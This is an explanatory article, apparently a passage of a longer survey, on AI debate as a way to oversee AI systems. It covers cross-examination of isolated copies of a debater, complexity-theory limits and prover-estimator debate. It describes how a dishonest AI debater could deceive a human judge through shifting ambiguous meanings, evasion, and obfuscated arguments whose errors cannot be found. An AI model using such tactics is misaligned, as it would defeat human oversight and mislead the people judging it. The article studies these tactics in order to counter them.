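With two necessary halves in each of ten rounds, this gives 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, as in the table. Bob would have to repeat the debate about 3,070 times to expose the flaw with 95% probability, whereas the judge could check all 1,024 claims once.

No cleverer rule would avoid this limitation within the same framework. The paper proves that if a protocol can only consult human judgement as a black box, the number of judgements it needs to find a flaw reliably must also grow in proportion to ρᵈ. An honest Alice whose argument is correct but fragile therefore loses unless she finds a sturdier one. This may be reasonable for a question about published evidence, where a conclusion that depends on a single uncertain paper deserves suspicion, but it is a serious restriction in mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate an entire proof.

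### Whether questions come apart

A claim that made sense in the first round can be hard to understand on its own several rounds later, so Barnes and colleagues gave the judge a transcript of all the rounds, even though the verdict was supposed to depend mainly on the last one. Debaters could also number a piece of text and refer back to it later, and the judge could trust that the number pointed to the original words. This saved space, but the words themselves could still be ambiguous, which became the team's next problem.

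Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested how well people could judge arguments for claims about film reviews when each participant saw only one step of the argument and not the review. When participants judged the main claim with no supporting argument, they were no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. When the arguments had one or two levels of supporting claims, the combined judgements beat chance across a range of settings. Participants could identify implausible steps in some of the arguments for false claims. Ought describes the analysis as exploratory and acknowledges limitations in its methods. The results are modest evidence that people can find some flaws without seeing the whole argument, though the subject was much simpler than those debate is meant for.

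Recursion also depends on a question dividing into parts that a judge can check. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions whose answers debaters could explain, and had trouble with one about the strange behaviour of slinkies. Videos clearly showed what happened, but none of the debaters or experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. The team didn't expect debate to work when a debater knows an answer only from observation. Even if their rules had met the 90% target, the result would have applied to questions chosen partly because they could be argued step by step.

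Weighing many pieces of evidence is harder to divide up. Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the pieces combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but they weren't sure it works in general. They also suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point. A debater could then present weak evidence as weak, and the opponent could attack it only if the debater had overstated its strength. People often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge, so Irving and colleagues wanted experiments before relying on this.

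An argument can also mislead even though each part of it looks fine. Irving and colleagues describe this problem for simulations that involve chance. Suppose each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, and a dishonest debater presents a simulated month in which it rains on all 30 days. Rain on any one day is plausible, so narrowing the debate to one day will reveal no error. But the chance of such a month is about 1 in a billion. The honest debater could expose the trick by pointing to the total number of rainy days, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a simple measure always exists.

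Expert judgement may be hard to divide into separate claims for a different reason. Buhl and colleagues note that plans and research taste (a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) may be hard to defend by deduction in AI research. An experienced researcher might prefer one experiment to another because of a general impression formed over years of work. Asked to justify the preference, they could list several reasons, and an opponent might refute one. Under the structured rules the researcher would then lose the debate, even though the refuted reason may have had little to do with the preference and the preferred experiment may still be the better one.

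## Cross-examining copies of the opponent

Narrowing a debate to one claim helps the judge only if the claim keeps the same meaning throughout. In the 2019 trials at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues found that debaters couldn't explain an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, so every argument left some details open. A dishonest debater could fill in those details later to defend whichever part of the argument was challenged. To stop this, the team let each debater question copies of the other.

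### One phrase with two meanings

Suppose Alice argues that Y is true because X is true and Y follows from X. X is vague and has two reasonable readings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. If Bob disputes X, Alice adopts the first reading. If he disputes the step from X to Y, she switches to the second. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, insists that they only meant a modest one.

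The example debate is about prime numbers. Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to her claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach five, she counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The dispute now depends on whether "between" includes 5.

| What "between 5 and 10" means | Are there two primes in that range? | Do the two counts give the number of primes up to 10? |
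|---|---|---|
| 5 and above | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, because 5 counts twice |
| Above 5 | No, only 7 | Yes |

Alice is wrong under either reading, but Bob has to choose where to attack before he knows which she will use. If he says there aren't two primes in the range, she names 5 and 7. If he says she has counted 5 twice, she replies that the range obviously starts above 5. Each reply sounds reasonable by itself, and the judge never hears both because each round covers only the disputed point.

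With cross-examination, Bob first asks a copy of Alice to define the phrase using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Bob then disputes the claim that there are two primes in that range, which the judge can check by looking at five numbers. If the copy had included 5, Bob would have accepted the two primes and objected that the counts don't add up to the total.

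In a case this simple, Bob could ask Alice in the open what she means. The problem becomes serious when any explanation that would remove the ambiguity is too long for the judge to read. In a physics debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the whole object including its air, whose displacement doesn't change, or only the remaining ice, more of which is now under water. The debater used whichever meaning protected the point under attack.

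Barnes and colleagues list several more readings of the same few words. "Displacement" might cover air as well as water, and "weight" might or might not allow for the slight lift that the surrounding air gives the iceberg. A statement's truth could depend on any of these readings. The honest debater could try to explain the switch in meaning to the judge, but this didn't work reliably, and the team expected it to work even less well for concepts harder than volume and displacement. The judge can't just rule against whoever is ambiguous, because honest debaters have the same character limit and so can be ambiguous too.

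### Questioning a copy

Under the team's rules, a debater can cross-examine the opponent instead of making an argument:

1. Bob picks something Alice wrote earlier and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The system makes a copy of Alice as she was immediately after writing that text. The copy knows nothing of what happened later.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
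4. Bob can repeat the question a moderate number of times, for example ten, each time to a new copy that hasn't seen the other answers.
5. He chooses which answer to show. The question and answer go into the transcript in place of his argument, with a note of who answered.

The judge reads only the exchange that Bob chooses, so he can ask many questions without using up the judge's time.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) illustrates the procedure with Bob questioning a copy of Alice from two moves earlier. For a language model, the copy can be the same model run again on the transcript up to that point. If the model also reasons privately before it writes, the copy would probably need that reasoning too, or it might be unable to explain its earlier statements. Barnes told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview for his podcast that saving earlier copies had made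 the team's debate rules feel much more promising, because it forces a debater to give consistent answers.

Bob can ask about facts as well as meanings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a version in which a debater erases the opponent's memory of the current debate and asks it to commit to whether a statement is true or false. The answer then goes back into the main debate. Barnes and colleagues expected debaters to use such questions before a debate starts, to build a stock of claims both sides accept.

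The procedure works because the copy answers without information about how Bob will use its answer. He might ask whether "between" includes 5 to attack either the two primes or the total, and the question doesn't indicate which. Alice has that information once he has made his objection. The copy would have it too if Bob worded the question as "You have already counted 5, so does 'between' include it?", and could then answer in a way that guards against the objection.

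One of the researchers explained in the comments on the write-up that copies also determine what a debater's own questions mean. A question means whatever a copy of the debater, made when the question was written, would say it means. The researcher was less sure how to define the debate's opening question, because it comes from a person, who can't be copied and whose meaning may depend on things they don't know yet.

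### What the judge does with the answers

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks copies of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. The judge's task depends on how the copies answer.

| Copies' answers | What the honest debater does | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Attacks the part of the argument that fails under that meaning | Whether that part is false, now that the meaning is fixed |
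| Inconsistent | Shows the judge two answers that conflict | Whether they really conflict, and whether it matters |
| Evasive | Rephrases the question, then shows the judge the refusals | Whether the question deserved a straight answer |

If the copies consistently say "only the ice", the honest debater can accept that more ice is now under water but object that this doesn't raise the total displacement, so the water needn't spill over. If they say "ice and air", the honest debater can object that the air hasn't sunk lower, because it has escaped. In both cases the judge still has to understand a little physics, but no longer has to work out what the words mean.

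Inconsistent answers are easier to judge. If each copy is equally likely to give either meaning, the chance that ten copies all agree is about 0.2%, so the honest debater will almost certainly get two conflicting answers to show. The judge can compare them without knowing any physics, but needs some judgement to tell a contradiction from a difference in wording. For example, a reader of the write-up pointed out that one copy might answer "dog" and another "canine", which should count as the same answer unless the difference matters to the debate.

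Letting debaters choose which answers to show could also hurt honest debaters. If an honest debater's copies misstate their meaning 1% of the time, an opponent who asks ten of them the same question has about a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer to show. If the opponent does this for ten different phrases, the chance rises to 63%. The judge would see a contradiction and, having been told to treat any lie as decisive, might rule against the honest side. Requiring debaters to report how many copies gave each answer would largely prevent this.

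Honest debaters can also use a word in two senses for good reasons. The same reader imagined someone using x to mean 2 in one place and, after squaring it, 4 in another, and thought showing each statement in context would probably clear this up.

The judge's decision is hardest when the copies evade the question. A copy might answer that the question is badly framed and that neither option is right. The honest debater can reword the question to address this and, if the copies still won't answer, show the judge their refusals. Evasion also limits what a debater can argue later. If its copies wouldn't say whether a claim is true and it then relies on that claim, the opponent can show the judge those answers.

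However, some questions have no straight answer. Another reader gave the example "Are viruses alive?", to which the honest reply is that it depends on what "alive" means. Punishing every refusal to answer would push honest debaters to commit to answers they don't believe, but accepting refusals lets dishonest debaters evade questions. Barnes and colleagues thought that if some dishonest strategy defeats cross-examination, it will probably combine evasion with inconsistency.

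*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* also considers giving debaters transparency tools, which examine what happens inside a model. A debater could then inspect an earlier copy of its opponent as well as question it, and show the judge any evidence of deception. Such evidence wouldn't depend on the copy answering truthfully, but the judge would have to understand it, and it could be much harder to read than a 200-character answer.

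### How copies raise the limit from PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, ordinary debate can settle problems in PSPACE but none beyond it. A computer can work out who would win under optimal play by trying every possible continuation of the debate one at a time, which takes only enough memory to hold one transcript.

Barnes and colleagues use a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol of its memory at a time by following fixed rules, to show what goes wrong beyond this limit. Suppose the machine runs for 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion, and its memory is far too large for the judge to read. Alice makes a false claim about its final state.

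If the states were small, Bob could do what he did with the primes. Alice would have to give the state halfway through the computation, and Bob would attack whichever half contained an error. After 30 rounds, they would be disputing a single step, which the judge could check. But these states are too large to write out, so Alice can only describe the halfway state vaguely.

This does little harm in the first round. The starting state is known, and exactly one halfway state follows from it. Barnes and colleagues also assume that exactly one halfway state leads to Alice's false ending. These two halfway states must differ in at least one bit, so Bob can ask Alice for that bit and choose his half based on her answer.

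After two rounds, however, the debate may be about a stretch in the middle of the computation whose beginning, midpoint and end Alice has described only vaguely. The beginning and the end may each fit an enormous number of precise midpoints, even though no midpoint fits both. Bob cannot find out which half contains the error with any manageable number of questions, because Alice can keep choosing answers that fit whichever half he is attacking.

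Cross-examination lets Bob ask copies of Alice as she was at the start of the debate about any bit of any state, such as bit 412 at step 7,000,000. If more than half of the copies would give the same value for each bit, those majority answers define every state exactly, as though Alice had written out the whole computation in advance. Nobody has to write out the values, which would number about 10¹⁸ with a memory of a billion bits.

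Bob can now halve the computation as before, using the values the copies would give. The debate ends with one step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. Alice then has two options:

- She can give the same values as her copies. The step then breaks the machine's rules, and the judge can see this.
- She can give a different value for some bit. Bob then asks copies from the start of the debate about that bit. Each has a better than even chance of contradicting her, so at least one of ten will do so more than 99.9% of the time.

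If the copies have no settled value for some bit, Bob asks about it repeatedly and shows the judge that they disagree.

The same method works for the exponentially long proofs that define NEXP. Alice claims that a valid proof exists, and her copies answer questions about its contents. If no valid proof exists, any proof the copies describe must contain an error, and Bob can lead the judge to it. If one does exist, an honest Alice's copies can describe it consistently, so Bob will find no error. A computer can no longer predict the winner by trying one continuation at a time, because a copy's answer in one continuation has to match the answers that copies would give in all the others.

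The formal proof is in a separate document about team games. One reader of the write-up found it hard to follow and asked for a statement of the theorem in standard terms. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* accepts the result and credits it to Barnes and Christiano.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for a different technique, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to an error. For a computation of 2³⁰ logical operations, the first debater would have to write down about a billion results. Questioning copies of the opponent avoids this, because the copies only have to give the values they are asked for.

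*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a version for computations that involve chance. Before each step, one debater states the probability that the next bit is a 1. If the other debater accepts it, the system draws the bit at random and the debate continues. A dispute ends the debate, and the judge decides whether the stated probability was accurate, with help from a source that represents human judgement and whose answers can vary.

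### What the argument assumes

The copies must be isolated. A copy's answer can't depend on anything that happened between the copying and the question, and copies can't pass messages to one another. Otherwise Alice could tell them which meaning she needs.

The honest debater must also know how the opponent's copies would answer. Bob can question them, but he can't ask about all 10¹⁸ values, so he has to know in advance which ones conflict. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making the two debaters copies of the same model, so each knows what the other knows.

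A reader objected that this doesn't follow. If you and a copy of yourself were racing to solve separate puzzles, you would each work on your own and know little about the other's, even if you could see it. Similarly, Bob might spend his effort on his own case and not learn the details of Alice's. Someone replied that the debaters were meant to share activations, the temporary results a model computes as it works, as well as trained parameters. In practice, this could mean consulting a single model twice. They called this detail uncertain, but a smaller uncertainty than whether anything of this kind will work at all.

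Finally, the argument assumes that the debaters can find an error in an exponentially large object. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one could use an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

### Classical proofs with several isolated provers

Complexity theorists had found the same jump from PSPACE to NEXP three decades earlier. Shamir proved that a verifier who questions a single prover can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. In a multi-prover interactive proof, the verifier questions two or more provers who can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once questioning starts. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a verifier can settle exactly the problems in NEXP this way, a result known as MIP = NEXP. Later work showed that two provers who each answer one question are enough.

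Police question suspects separately for a similar reason. Two people with a false alibi may have agreed that they were at a restaurant, but not on where they sat or who paid. A verifier can likewise ask one prover about a whole step of a computation and the other about a single bit in that step. Neither prover knows what the other was asked, so their answers will reliably match only if both describe the same computation, fixed in advance.

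Cross-examination creates isolated witnesses by copying one debater. It differs from a multi-prover proof mainly in who asks the questions. In a multi-prover proof, all the provers try to get the verifier to accept the claim, so the verifier has to find any lie without help. As with a single prover, this takes random questions and a translation into polynomials. In a debate, the opponent knows where the lie is and chooses the questions, so no translation is needed.

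This matters for questions that depend on human judgement, which nobody knows how to turn into polynomials. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that central theorems about interactive proofs, including IP = PSPACE, become false when the computation can consult a black box, such as a person whose verdicts have no known formula. Competing provers can still make efficient checking possible then. Cross-examination seems to fit this approach, since the judge has to check only one small step, which could be a human judgement. But this mathematical advantage doesn't help if the opponent can't find the lie.

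### Substitutes for human debaters

Barnes and colleagues wanted to test their rules with people, who can't be copied, so they designed two substitutes meant to give human debaters the same incentives.

The first is good-faith backtracking. If Alice answers a question about something she wrote earlier in a way Bob didn't expect, they return to the round in which she wrote it. Alice confirms her answer, and they replay the debate from there, so Bob can make different moves knowing what she meant. Once they get through a debate without backtracking, Bob has been able to predict every answer he wanted to use, which has the same effect as Alice committing to those answers at the start.

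In principle, this could take exponentially long, and a debater who was about to lose could keep backtracking. The debaters also have to tell each other enough about their arguments to avoid constant surprises. Barnes and colleagues thought relying on good faith was reasonable because the purpose was to imitate a mechanism that AI debaters could use without good faith.

The other substitute uses teams of two:

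1. Alice and Bob each have a partner, who leaves the room before the debate starts.
2. Alice and Bob debate, and can write notes about what they mean. Both debaters can read the notes, but the judge can't.
3. Suppose Bob suspects that Alice has changed the meaning of something she wrote in round 2. He challenges her answer.
4. Alice's partner comes in, reads the debate and notes up to round 2 only, and answers the same question.
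5. Bob's partner reads the whole debate so far and both answers, then guesses which answer came from Alice's partner.
6. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins the debate.

If Alice has adapted her answer to what happened later, it should differ from her partner's, and Bob's partner should usually be able to tell which is which. Otherwise, the two answers should be hard to tell apart. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this method and expected it to need further work.

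### Winning a challenge by guessing

Readers of the write-up soon noticed that a team expecting to lose the debate can improve its chances by making a baseless challenge, because Bob's partner has a 50% chance of guessing correctly even if Alice has been honest. Suppose Bob's team has a 30% chance of persuading the judge and may challenge once. This table shows its chance of winning under different rules.

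| Rule | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| No challenge | 30% |
| Partner guesses, and a wrong guess loses the debate | 50% |
| Partner guesses, and the debate continues after a wrong guess | 65% |
| Challenge succeeds only if the two answers differ, and a failed one loses the debate | 5% |
| Challenge succeeds only if the two answers differ, and the debate continues after a failed one | 33.5% |

The last two rows use a fix that one reader proposed, and assume that honest teammates give different answers 5% of the time. Bob asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round. Alice answers, her partner answers from her notes up to that round, and Bob's team wins only if the answers differ. Guessing no longer helps, so a baseless challenge succeeds only when honest teammates disagree. A failed challenge also needs a penalty, as the last row shows, or a losing team would still gain by trying.

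The reader saw that Bob could exploit this rule by asking a question so obscure that honest teammates might well disagree, such as whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Another reader noticed that Alice and her partner could agree to always answer "yes". The organisers could prevent this by randomly reversing the question for one of them, so that Alice is asked whether the animal is a dog and her partner is asked whether it is not a dog. But then Bob would be limited to questions that are easy to reverse. The reader who proposed the fix replied that Bob could also word the question so that a "yes" would help his argument.

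Yes-or-no questions may also miss some of the trickery. In a word-guessing game, for example, your opponent could keep changing the word to another that fits the answers so far. Asking the opponent and their partner separately for the word would expose this, because the partner wouldn't know which word to give, but if you asked only whether there is a word, both would say yes.

Another objection was that Alice's partner might predict how the debate would go and work out which answer she needed. The reader who raised it preferred to drop the partners and have Bob question Alice directly as soon as he suspected an ambiguity. If her answer undermined his line of attack, he would start again on the other part of her argument. This would be more secure but slower.

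AI debaters don't need human partners, so the guessing problem wouldn't arise for them. Obscure questions could still be a problem, because copies of an honest model might also disagree about them. The substitutes matter mainly because researchers testing cross-examination with human debaters have to use something like them.

### Training might not settle

Barnes and colleagues had a more basic worry about AI debaters. A dishonest debater needs its copies to give the same answers as one another without the honest debater being able to predict them. These aims conflict because the honest debater is another copy of the same model.

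They illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates have to play the same move or their team loses, and they can't coordinate without the other team finding out. If a team settles on rock, the other team can predict this and play paper. If the players choose at random to be unpredictable, teammates will fail to match two-thirds of the time. The game therefore has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the teams choose, at least one team could do better by changing its own. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the same is true of debates with cross-examination.

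The claim that optimal play is honest assumes that an optimal strategy exists and that training approaches it. If there is no equilibrium, training might cycle through different ways of misleading the opponent and never settle on honesty, though nobody has shown that this happens. Whether it matters may depend on how much a debater gains by lying unpredictably. If every inconsistent answer loses the debate, dishonest debaters have little reason to be unpredictable.

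Barnes and colleagues also worried that a dishonest debater who would otherwise lose could force a draw by delaying the debate or confusing the judge, and that cross-examination might create new ways to do this. For example, a debater might answer every question with a long list of qualifications, so that its opponent needs many rounds to pin it down. The team planned to look for such strategies and change the rules to block any they found.

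### Evidence that it works

Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples. This is weak evidence because the debates were internal, the people running them had designed the rules, and the write-up gives no figures comparing accuracy with and without cross-examination. The human debaters also had to use a substitute for copying, so even a clear improvement would be little evidence of how well the method works with isolated copies of a model. Barnes told Filan that many of people's immediate worries about debate could be fixed, but she still wasn't confident it would work overall.

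The larger experiments on QuALITY stories, by Michael et al. and Khan et al., don't fill this gap. They let the judge ask questions, but the debaters couldn't question copies of each other. Stories may also be a poor test, because debates about them are mostly over what happened in the text, and debaters can quote it directly. Cross-examination should help most when an argument depends on technical terms the judge doesn't understand, as in the physics debates.

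Tests in which one language model questions another are closer to the mechanism, but can leave out important parts of it. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, for example, the questioner checked an answer but didn't defend a rival one, so it had no incentive to find a contradiction and wouldn't be expected to know where to look for one. Such tests can show whether wrong answers tend to lead to contradictions under questioning, but not what happens when a model is trained to win and learns to keep a false story consistent.

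*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a post by a former competitive debater, proposes borrowing cross-examination from American policy debate, where an opponent questions each speaker for three minutes after their opening speech. The post argues that this exposes errors, deception and bad citations. But the speaker has heard the whole debate and can shape each answer to fit it. Questioning an earlier copy of the speaker prevents this. The author found Barnes's work after publishing the post, and added that it would be interesting to revisit that work with today's reasoning models.

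Two AI debate researchers who used to compete in debating were sceptical of borrowing from human formats. David Africa replied that self-play works best when both sides have the same role, and that extra roles and rules would need a good justification because they make a protocol harder to analyse. His objection applies less to Barnes and colleagues' version, in which either debater can question the other. Ethan Elasky pointed out that competitive debaters make their whole argument in their opening speeches, while the theory of AI debate concerns exploring arguments too large to write out. Both thought human debating was more useful for showing how debates go wrong, for example when debaters learn to speak very fast or use fashionable phrases because judges reward it.

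To test whether copies help, researchers could compare three kinds of debate on the same questions: one without cross-examination, one in which debaters cross-examine the current opponent, and one in which they cross-examine isolated earlier copies of it. If isolation matters, judges should be more accurate with copies than with the current opponent, especially on questions that depend on an ambiguous term. The debaters would need to train against each other under each set of rules, because untrained models may not exploit ambiguities.

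## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Cross-examination can stop a dishonest debater from changing what an argument means, but the honest debater still has to find the part that is false. Narrowing a debate round by round also requires the honest debater to pick the branch that contains the error. Both methods fail if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but not where. Copies of the opponent may answer every question consistently, and the honest debater won't know which answer to attack.

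In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often make arguments whose flaws neither debater could find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Such an argument contains a few false steps that make its conclusion wrong, but it is too large for anyone to find them by checking steps at random.

The 617-digit number RSA-2048 provides a simple example. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these subclaims must be false. If an honest debater could always tell which one, they could find the factors by narrowing the range each round, but there is no known efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer.

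### Eight errors in 1,024 intervals

In the earlier example of counting primes, Bob could always tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Now suppose the range is too large for either of them to count the primes in even half of it, and Alice used a quick method that is usually right. A published table gives the total for the whole range but not for smaller parts, so both know that her figure is eight too high but not where she went wrong. After ten divisions there are 1,024 small intervals. Alice has counted one prime too many in eight of them, and the judge can check only one interval.

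Bob can only guess which half to pursue. If the errors are spread evenly, his first choice leaves four of them, his second leaves two and his third leaves one. Each of the seven remaining choices then has an even chance of losing the last error. The debate therefore ends on a faulty interval with probability

8/1,024 = 1/2⁷ = 1/128.

In the other 127 cases out of 128, the judge finds that Alice's last figure is correct, and she wins.

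Bob would need about 382 such debates to have a 95% chance of exposing an error. The judge could do as well by spot-checking about 320 different intervals, so the debates save no work. With 30 divisions and the same eight errors, Bob's chance of exposing an error in a single debate falls to 1 in 134 million. Long computations are an obvious source of arguments like this, and Barnes and colleagues discussed a "long computation problem" in their earlier write-up.

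### What the human debates showed

The physics debates also produced obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. They published three, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, each as a tree of subclaims. There seemed to be no easy way to find the error in any of them without looking at every subclaim. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

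One method for constructing these arguments doesn't require the dishonest debater to know much. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. They then argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports their answer, and defend both points the same way.

Alice can argue for a false conclusion F by picking a claim A that neither debater can settle and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these statements is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false, and if A is false, so is the first. With some care, she can split both statements again so that exactly one of the resulting four is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, one of them false, and Alice can't tell which one any better than Bob can.

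These results are worked examples, not a measured error rate, and the same team designed the rules and built the arguments. They show that people can make such arguments, but not how often a debater trained to win would use them. Barnes and Christiano thought the tactic was less clearly useful in free-text debates, where dishonest debaters have easier tricks, such as being ambiguous or changing the subject.

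### Why the judge can't reject every argument that is hard to check

The judge could refuse to accept any argument that is too large to check. This would block every obfuscated argument, but it would also reject many correct ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the honest argument for each of two of their physics questions. Each already had around 30 subclaims, and an error in any of many subclaims could undermine the whole argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

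A dishonest debater can attack a correct argument by saying that it must contain an error somewhere, which is also what an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument. Spot checks do little to help the judge tell the two apart. If one step of a 1,024-step argument is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will find no errors 98% of the time, just as if the argument were correct.

Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument differs from the debater's own reasons for a belief, but an honest expert's argument may too. The expert may have relied on an intuition that the judge doesn't share, and then has to replace it with many explicit steps.

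The honest debater could also argue that any error in their argument would be easy to find, so the opponent's failure to find one is evidence that there is none. This might work for RSA-2048, because a judge could learn that checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier than finding factors. In physics, the debater may know only from solving many problems that one approach tends to be clear and that mistakes tend to be hard to see in another, and this is hard to prove to an outsider.

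Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can be trusted only on claims they could verify with the resources they have. In complexity theory terms, this lowers the limit on what debate can decide from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, a class like NP except that the checker can use randomness and may occasionally make a mistake. They thought this was a serious loss, because experts can justifiably be 90% confident of many things they could not demonstrate step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time.

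### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* accepts a limit of this kind and shows that a debate then needs little human judgement. Because one debater writes out the whole argument, an honest opponent can find the error by reading through it. For a problem that takes T steps to solve, honest debaters need computing time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If human judgement is consistent, the number of judgements needed does not depend on the argument's length.

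This assumes that someone can write out the full argument in a form that people could check with enough time and care. It also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step, which the paper acknowledges may overestimate what AI systems can do.

Human judgements also vary. In the earlier example of reviewing scientific studies, Alice might say that three-quarters of people would find a serious flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of K, a measure of how far small changes in people's answers can shift the conclusion. The published formula requires millions of ratings even when K is 1, although a more careful analysis might reduce this.

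The larger drawback is that when an argument is too long to write down, debaters can no longer examine just a small part of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. Under doubly-efficient debate, the system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

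### Betting on an error without finding it

Prover-estimator debate keeps recursion but changes what the opponent has to do. Alice is the prover, who makes the argument, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each part of it is to be true. In the 2026 version, the protocol works like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
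2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
4. The system works out how likely the claim would be if Bob's new probabilities were right, and compares this with his earlier estimate. Alice gains if the earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
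5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. Human judgement settles the last claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict and whether she predicted the direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The possible rewards grow with each round, so an honest Alice who exposes Bob late more than recovers her earlier losses.

Suppose an argument needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Under the earlier rules, Bob would have to pick the false one, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right. Now he can say that the conclusion is false and that exactly one subclaim is wrong, with each equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives every subclaim a 99% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 4.

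Alice then has to pick a subclaim and bet against Bob's 99% probability. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so on average she gains nothing. Bob only has to know how uncertain to be. The paper proves more generally that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average gain from such bets close to zero.

This wouldn't work if Alice knew which subclaim was false. She could pick any of the other 99 and gain 0.01 every time. A reader asked about this under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post explaining the protocol. Irving replied that the debaters are meant to have the same knowledge and methods, for example because they are the same model, and that Bob could also look at Alice's reasoning. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't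 defend against.

### Correct arguments that fail the stability test

Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true and Alice knows it. A dishonest Bob can deny the conclusion and assign the same 99% probability to each subclaim. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, so Alice can win very little by betting against him.

The protocol therefore guarantees honest provers a win only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims can cause only a small error in his probability for the conclusion. If each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's can be off by at most ρε, where ρ is fixed in advance. The earlier example of 66 supporting papers out of 99 passes with ρ = 4. The argument with 100 necessary steps fails with the same ρ, because errors of 0.01 in the subclaims'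 probabilities allow an error of 1 in the conclusion's, and the limit is 0.04.

This table applies the protocol's reward formula to both arguments, with ρ = 4 and only one round of subclaims before the final check. Both conclusions are true.

| Alice's argument | Her average reward if Bob is honest | Her average reward if Bob denies the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers must support the claim, and 66 do | 0.06 | 0.26 |
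| All 100 steps must be true, and they are | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Bob wants to minimize Alice's reward. Honesty works better for him with the papers, because to deny their conclusion he has to doubt each supporting paper by about 26 percentage points. Lying works better with the 100 steps, and Alice then gets almost as little as she would for a false argument.

An honest prover can make an argument about a program sturdier by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the judge can still conclude the code probably works even if Bob doubts any one of them. Brown-Cohen and Irving write that enough independent pieces of evidence can always be turned into a stable argument, much as a majority vote corrects a few wrong votes. But the judge then has to know whether the evidence is independent, because ten newspaper reports that all rely on the same witness, for example, should count as one.

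Mathematical proofs usually fail the stability test, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form software can check, and use the protocol for less precise evidence. Bob can defeat false arguments even when they are unstable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

### Objections and a first test

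The main theorem in an earlier preprint of the paper was wrong. That version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, whereas the corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the project as co-authors, found and fixed the error.

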